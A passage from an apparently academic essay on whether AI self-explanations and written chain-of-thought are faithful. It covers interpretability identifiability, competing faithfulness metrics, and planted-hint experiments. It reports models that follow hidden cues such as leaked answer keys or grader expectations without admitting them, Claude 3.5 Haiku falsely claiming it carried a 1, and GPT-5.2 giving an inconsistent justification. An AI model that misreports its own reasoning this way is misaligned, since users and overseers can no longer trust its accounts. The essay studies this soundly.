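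The method compares two networks without requiring anyone to state an account of how either one works. It makes variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task, and compares the internal activity of all the variants. If variants of the first network resemble variants of the second as closely as variants of the same network resemble each other, the two networks probably work in the same way. The score runs from 0, when the two sets of variants are easy to tell apart, to 1, when they are indistinguishable.

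They tested this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for the task and made 100 networks for each. Four of the procedures sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence, and the other two count to find duplicates. Different sorting procedures had an average score of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting procedures.

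Counting and sorting networks can reject the same list for different reasons. If a list contains two 7s, a counting network rejects it because a number is repeated, while a sorting network rejects it because the sorted list does not match. Each of the 600 networks was at least 96 per cent accurate, so nearly all their outputs were the same, but their internal activity clearly distinguished the counting networks from the sorting networks.

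The method also separated trained language models by family. On the task with Mary and John, similarity scores averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. Other researchers had already found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

Sun and Toneva still have to restrict the maps because, as they note, if every map is allowed, every circuit carries out every account and all the families merge into one. Their measure compares activity using linear transformations, so it relies on an assumption similar to the one Sutter and colleagues questioned. To make variants of a language model, they also had to know which parts belonged to its circuit, and they took this from earlier studies that each reported one circuit. But they show that, under a modest restriction, there can be a clear fact about which of two kinds of reason a network's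 output depended on, even if there is no fact about which exact circuit to report.

### Asking more of the network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the question as a statistical problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the large number of comparisons, a standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. The paper argues that many methods for explaining neural networks have produced similar false positives, finding plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

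In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the possible observations would be enough to single out its value. The paper applies this idea to explanations. Researchers must first specify the questions an explanation should answer about the network, the kinds of explanation they will accept, and how they will measure errors. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one acceptable candidate has the smallest error. If several tie, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one.

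*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also distinguishes two sources of ties. If the set of acceptable explanations is too large, the remedy is to restrict it, for example by limiting the maps. If the tie comes from overdetermination in the network, the remedy is to ask more questions, usually by intervening in more specific ways. Adding a question can remove explanations from a perfect tie but can never add any.

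The price-first and price-last networks illustrate both remedies. If we ask only which hotels a network recommends, the two algorithms fit equally well. We can tell them apart by asking what happens when we remove the good price and keep the backup off. But that question has one answer only if we have settled which part of the network is the backup, which requires restricting the maps. In these networks the backup is a single unit, so even the strictest maps are enough.

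Someone who believes that a network has one true algorithm can accept all of this but, as the paper notes, can claim to have found that algorithm only if it is identifiable, meaning that the evidence singles it out. Someone who thinks there is no single true algorithm can also accept it, and will regard the tied explanations as equally correct. They still disagree about whether one of the explanations could be the true one even if no possible intervention could distinguish between them, though it is hard to see what fact about a neural network would make it so.

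A statement about the reason can still be determinate when accounts tie, provided the tied accounts agree on it. On all four formulas that fitted the second XOR network, its output was 1 because at least one input was on but not both. A researcher can report this without choosing a formula or a neuron. For the original hotel network, the tied accounts are the five sufficient reasons, which have in common only that the hotel had enough in its favour.

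## Whether a faithful self-explanation needs a single reason

When the traveller asked why the assistant had recommended this hotel, it answered that the price was good. Such an answer is a self-explanation, and it is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. But if the assistant worked like the original hotel network, no single feature was the reason for its choice, so it is unclear what a faithful answer would have reported.

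1. A self-explanation that names something as the reason for an output is faithful only if that thing was the reason.
2. When many weak features together fix an output, often nothing was *the* reason for it.
3. So in those cases, a self-explanation that names a reason is neither faithful nor unfaithful.

If this is right, researchers who measure faithfulness are often measuring something that doesn't exist, and the traveller could hardly accuse the assistant of giving a false reason.

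Research on *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its final answer, gives the second premise some support. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues note that models process information in many places at once, while an explanation is a single sequence of sentences. A model that divides 24 by 3 may recall the answer, recognise the eight times table and carry out the division, all in parallel. In their view, one narrative can capture at most one of these pathways. That is too strong, since a sequence of sentences can describe simultaneous events, as a football report does. More importantly, Barez and colleagues accept something like the second premise but reject the conclusion. They consider such a narrative *unfaithful* because it leaves out influences that mattered.

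The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If nothing was the reason for the recommendation, then "the price was the reason" seems to be false, which would make it unfaithful. Philosophers have had the same dispute about the sentence "the present king of France is bald". Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that it is false, because there is no such king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that it is neither true nor false, because the question of whether he is bald does not arise. The third step requires Strawson's view. But even on that view, the assistant has told the traveller nothing true, so calling its explanation "neither faithful nor unfaithful" is a weak defence.

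A bigger problem is that the first premise requires the thing named to have been *the* reason. A person who says "because the price was good" need not mean that price was the only reason. If the premise required only *a* reason, an output with many reasons would pose no difficulty, because a faithful explanation could name any of them. How much of the argument holds therefore depends on what researchers mean by faithfulness, and they mean several different things.

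### What the definitions assume

Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, define faithfulness as a binary value. It is 1 if the computation described in the written reasoning produced the answer, and 0 if the answer came from features the reasoning omits or from some other computation. They say nobody can observe this value directly. Researchers approximate it by planting a decisive cue that the reasoning doesn't mention, or by asking experts to judge.

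This definition comes closest to requiring a single reason. It allows an explanation to cite many factors, but it assumes that either those factors or something else produced the answer. In the hotel network, if "produced" means "were enough for", the cited factors must total at least 5.

| Features the explanation cites | Their total | Total of the features it omits | Which were enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
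| price | 3 | 5 | the omitted ones |
| price and distance | 5 | 3 | the cited ones |
| price and reviews | 4 | 4 | neither |

The definition does not give an answer for the last row. Anyone who insists that there is a yes-or-no fact in such cases must either accept the argument's conclusion about them or give a better account of what "produced" means.

Mohammad and colleagues also prove that some tests can't distinguish a faithful mechanism from one in which the described reasoning has no effect. If a test uses only a model's responses to a set of changes, it must give the same score to any two mechanisms that respond identically to all of them. The price-first and price-last networks are such a pair if we change only the hotel's features. This is underdetermination, not indeterminacy, because someone who looks at the hidden units can tell the two networks apart. Mohammad and colleagues'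 own detector does use internal states, but it still gives no verdict on 51 per cent of the texts. The lack of a verdict means that the evidence is too weak, not that there is no fact of the matter.

A graded definition avoids the gap in the table. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, divide a model's written reasoning into steps and identify, for each step, a smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. They then measure how much the model's prediction of each step, and of the answer, depends on what it has already written. Some of this dependence, D₂, is on the steps that logically support the new one. The rest, D₁, is on other steps. The unfaithful share is

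D₁ ÷ (D₁ + D₂).

The measure gives a degree of unfaithfulness, so it requires neither a single reason nor a yes-or-no verdict. If 8 units of dependence are on supporting steps and 2 are on others, the reasoning is 20 per cent unfaithful. Overdetermination is still a problem, because if the reasoning reaches the answer by two separate routes, each route is a smallest sufficient set and the definition uses only one of them. Any dependence on the other route counts as unfaithful, even though the model wrote that route down. The measure also covers only dependence on earlier written steps, so it would not count the direct effect of a cue in the question.

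Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, focus mainly on that direct route. They want information from the question to reach the answer through the written reasoning, and they state three requirements.

- *Sufficiency*: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- *Completeness*: once we know the reasoning, the question tells us almost nothing more about the answer.
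- *Necessity*: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

These requirements apply to the written reasoning as a whole, so reasoning that cites five considerations can meet them as well as reasoning that cites one. However, necessity requires that the model would not have reached its answer without the written reasoning. A model that had another way to reach the answer could fail this test even if it used that reasoning.

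Redundancy of this kind might explain one of Jia and colleagues' results. They compared Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to a panel of four other language models, Qwen's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3 per cent. Qwen also scored as more faithful on a measure of necessity based on how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the reasoning. It scored as less faithful on another measure, based on how much the answer changed when the model could not read its reasoning at all. Jia and colleagues regard the second measure as unreliable. But if a model can also answer straight from the question, its answer would change little when it could not read its reasoning.

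Other researchers compare self-explanations with a model's internal states. In *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) asked two Gemma models questions that require one intermediate step, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The answer is Sweden, because Ingmar Bergman directed it. The researchers asked for a justification and noted which director it named. They then decoded the model's internal states in seven layers, and counted the justification as faithful if the same name appeared in at least one layer. By this test, 22.8 per cent of the smaller model's explanations were faithful, and 23.6 per cent of the larger one's.

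Bhan and colleagues chose these questions because each has exactly one intermediate fact for the explanation to name. The single reason therefore comes from the design of the experiment, not from the definition of faithfulness, and researchers could look for several considerations in the same way. The score also depends on how many layers must contain the name. If "Bergman" appeared in two of the seven layers, the explanation would score 1 under the lenient rule they used, 0 under a rule that required all seven, and 0.29 if the layers were averaged. Finding the name in a layer also doesn't show that the answer depended on it. Bhan and colleagues warn that they may have decoded too few internal states, which could partly explain the low rates.

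The fifth definition doesn't mention internal states. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. The observer, which is another language model, sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question in which one or two features are different. It predicts the answer to the altered question twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

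(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

The score is the share of errors that an explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent gives a score of one third. In tests of 18 models on 7,000 altered questions about health, business and ethics, the scores ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, so the benefit didn't come from plausibility alone.

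About 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight and kill four men, and making it swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. We can see that something is wrong with its explanation without deciding whether its original choice had a single reason.

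### Planted hints

Experiments on faithfulness have mostly avoided overdetermined outputs. Researchers add a cue to a question and look at the cases where the cue changes the model's answer. The cue is then a but-for cause of the new answer, so there is a definite fact for the explanation to report.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the order. Chen and colleagues later tested models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

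*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint favouring a particular wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. The other five changed the answer to the one they favoured in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, about a third.

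Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. The second searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor, and passed the text to a panel of three language models only if it found none.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
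|---|---|---|
| the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| a Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| tags in the question give this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| a leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| all five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods disagree most about the hint that a professor favours an answer. A model might write that a professor favours B, write that it will work the problem out for itself, and then give a poor argument for B. This response mentions the hint but doesn't state that the model relied on it, so whether it "acknowledges" the hint is ambiguous. Both methods start from cases where the answer changed when the hint was added. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so a few of the changes may have been due to chance.

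Which text we treat as the explanation also matters. In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their working but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its working and never in a final answer. Someone who reads only the final answer could therefore miss a reason that the model had written in its working.

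A hint that changes the answer isn't necessarily the only reason for the new one, as Bhan and colleagues point out about altered inputs in general. Suppose a model gives option A a score of 6 and option B a score of 5, and a hint adds 2 to B. B now wins by 7 to 6. It would have lost without the hint, but also without the evidence that gave it the first 5 points. An explanation that cites only this evidence is true but incomplete, because it leaves out the hint. The experiments therefore assume that a faithful explanation mentions a planted cue that changed the answer, but not that the answer had a single reason.

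For the same reason, these experiments reveal little about outputs like the hotel recommendation. In the two thirds of runs that Young did not count, a hint may still have strengthened a choice the model would have made anyway, much as the pool did for the hotel. The experiments show that models often leave out a decisive influence, but they don't show what a faithful explanation should include when no influence was decisive.

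That gap matters more as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues say in a summary of their paper that the method no longer works on the strongest models, because planted cues seldom change those models' answers. Claude Opus 4 had begun to reliably ignore the cues, and Anthropic stopped using the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How a model added 36 and 59

The best-known example of a false self-explanation involved no planted cue. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "What is 36+59?" when it had to reply in one word. They found two pathways working in parallel. One estimated the size of the result, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together, the pathways produced 95.

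When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Barez and colleagues cite this as an example of an explanation that leaves out the shortcuts a model used.

Neither pathway was the single reason for the answer, because the estimate and the last digit each left several numbers possible. According to the argument, the model's explanation that it carried a 1 should therefore be neither faithful nor unfaithful. But the researchers found no step in which it did so, and if there was none, the explanation is false. We can see that carrying was not one of the pathways without knowing which pathway mattered more, or even whether that question makes sense.

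There are some reasons to be cautious about calling the model's explanation false. The first part is close to the truth, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. The tracing method also captures only part of what happens in a model, so it could have missed a pathway that carries the 1. And "how did you get that?" can be a request to show how anyone would get 95, in which case the model explained the arithmetic correctly and made no false claim about itself. According to the researchers, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

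This explanation gives a false account of the model's process, but the definition based on prediction would not rule it out. Someone who believed that the model carries the 1 would still correctly predict its answers, such as 96 for 37 + 59.

### Four answers about the hotel

The same two standards, truth about the process and usefulness for prediction, lead to different judgements when we apply them to the hotel network. The assistant might give the traveller any of four answers: "because of the price", "only because of the price", "several things, mainly price" or "because of the view", although the network has no input for views.

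We can score the answers by how well they help an observer predict the network's recommendations for altered hotels. Removing one or two features from our hotel gives 15 altered hotels. The network still recommends 11 of them and rejects the four that lack the good price and one other feature. An observer who has no explanation and assumes the recommendation never changes gets 11 of 15 right.

An observer who hears that the price was the reason, or the only reason, might predict a rejection whenever the good price is missing. That prediction is right for 14 hotels and wrong only for the hotel that lacks nothing but the good price. An observer who hears "several things, mainly price" might guess that the hotel would still be accepted if it lost any one feature, but not if it lost the good price and something else. That guess is right every time, although only a shrewd observer would make it.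 "Because of the view" does not help an observer predict the choice, because none of the changes affects the view.

| Answer | Is it true of the original network? | Correct predictions out of 15 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "because of the price" | yes, if it means that price was one of the reasons | 14 | 75% |
| "only because of the price" | no | 14 | 75% |
| "several things, mainly price" | yes | 15 | 100% |
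| "because of the view" | no | 11 | 0% |

The explanation "because of the view" is the clearest counterexample to the argument. The network had no information about the view, so this explanation is false no matter how many reasons the recommendation had. "Only because of the price" is also false, because the other features affected the recommendation too.

"Because of the price" is harder to judge. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence states from what a speaker suggests by saying it. "Some of the guests complained" suggests that not all of them did, but the speaker can add "in fact, all of them did" without contradiction. Similarly, naming one reason suggests that it was the main or only one, but the assistant can add "among other things". On this view the answer is true, and it misleads only if the traveller takes it to mean that nothing else mattered. Someone who thinks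 "because" itself means "for this reason alone" will call the answer false. The two sides disagree about what "because" means, but they can accept the same description of the network.

An answer can also be true but lead to bad predictions. The pool contributed to the recommendation, so "because of the pool" is true in the same sense as "because of the price". But an observer who predicted a rejection whenever the pool was missing would be right about only 8 of the 15 hotels. The score is (8 − 11) ÷ (15 − 11), or −75 per cent, which is worse than having no explanation.

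The price-last network shows the opposite fault. It recommends the same hotels, so all the scores in the table stay the same, but it didn't use the price to recommend our hotel. All four answers are therefore false for this network, including the one that scores 100 per cent.

Adding more factors to a one-reason explanation makes it broader but not easier to test. A list of features doesn't tell the traveller whether the hotel needed all of them to be chosen or whether each alone would have been enough. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes this point about language models that explain human decisions. An explanation must specify what it claims to be right about, or there is nothing definite to evaluate. It may cite several causes, but it should make clear whether they are rivals, joint contributors or successive steps.

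For the hotel, a good answer might be "it had more than enough in its favour, and the price counted most". This is shorter than the complete reason, with its five alternatives, and it shows the traveller how the factors combined. Someone could also check its claims by changing the hotel's features and running the network again.

Part of the argument holds, because a choice may have no definite main reason when two factors matter about equally, or when their order depends on which other hotel we use for comparison. With trained networks, rival accounts of the same computation may also differ on which considerations the network represented. A self-explanation that makes a claim about such a point may be neither faithful nor unfaithful. But a model can often avoid such claims, and most of what people want to know, such as whether the price played any part, doesn't depend on them.

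### When the answer depends on the written reasoning

The explanations discussed so far come after the choice. If a model instead writes out its reasoning first and its answer depends on what it wrote, the text may give the answer a definite reason that it would otherwise have lacked.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this in small language models that they trained on arithmetic. Each problem has a question, one written step and an answer, for example

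2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The answer is 96, not −1, because the arithmetic wraps around at 97, as a clock does at 12. A model could get 96 by subtracting 19 from the 18 it has just written, or it could ignore that step and work from the question. To find out which, the researchers replaced the number in the written step. If 18 is changed to 20, a model that uses the written step will answer 1, while a model that ignores it will still answer 96.

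The researchers trained many models on data with different error rates. When errors were rare, the models followed the written step. The researchers think this is because training favours the simpler rule, and one subtraction is simpler than a multiplication and a subtraction. When the written steps were wrong too often, the models learned to ignore them. Some models went through a mixed phase between the two methods, in which both the question and the written step affected the answer, and their uncertainty rose.

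The explanation "I got 96 by subtracting 19 from 18" is true of a model that follows its written step perfectly and false of one that skips the step. In the mixed phase, the written step is one influence among others. With error-free data, the models' ordinary answers could not have distinguished these cases, but changing the written step did.

The assistant could work the same way. Suppose it writes "I will choose by price" and then recommends our hotel, but would have recommended a different one if we had changed the sentence to "I will choose by location". If the hotel's other features can affect the choice only through that sentence, they can't act as a backup. The sentence then plays the same role as the comfort unit in the earlier example, and the price is the reason for the choice.

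Not all written reasoning has this effect. If the assistant writes down all five features and then adds them up, its answer depends on the text, but the text is as overdetermined as the original network. Barez and colleagues distinguish reasoning that affects the answer from reasoning that is faithful, because a text can influence the answer and still leave out other influences. Sometimes the answer doesn't follow the text. In one of their examples, a model wrongly gives the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change.

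Deleting a step doesn't settle whether the model used it either. In another of their examples, researchers removed the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues conclude that the model wasn't relying on that step. But as with the hotel's price, the model may have used the step and also had another way to reach 12.

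Jia and colleagues tested four changes to training that discourage a model from going straight from the question to the answer. One prevents the answer from drawing directly on the question while training adjusts the weights, which strengthens the incentive to use the written reasoning. In experiments with models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, the changes made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning. So whether an output has a definite written reason depends partly on how developers train the model.

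Mayne and colleagues doubt that an explanation must have caused an answer to be faithful. They expect better models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so fewer explanations will have caused the answers they explain. Such an explanation can still be accurate, just as a witness can accurately describe an accident they didn't cause. That seems right, but an accurate explanation can't be more definite than the process it describes. If the assistant added up five features, an accurate explanation has to mention more than one of them.

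When the answer depends on reasoning the assistant wrote first, the reason for the answer can be more definite. If the assistant writes that it will choose a hotel by price and then does so, price is the reason it chose that hotel. But many weak influences may also have led it to write "price" rather than "location".
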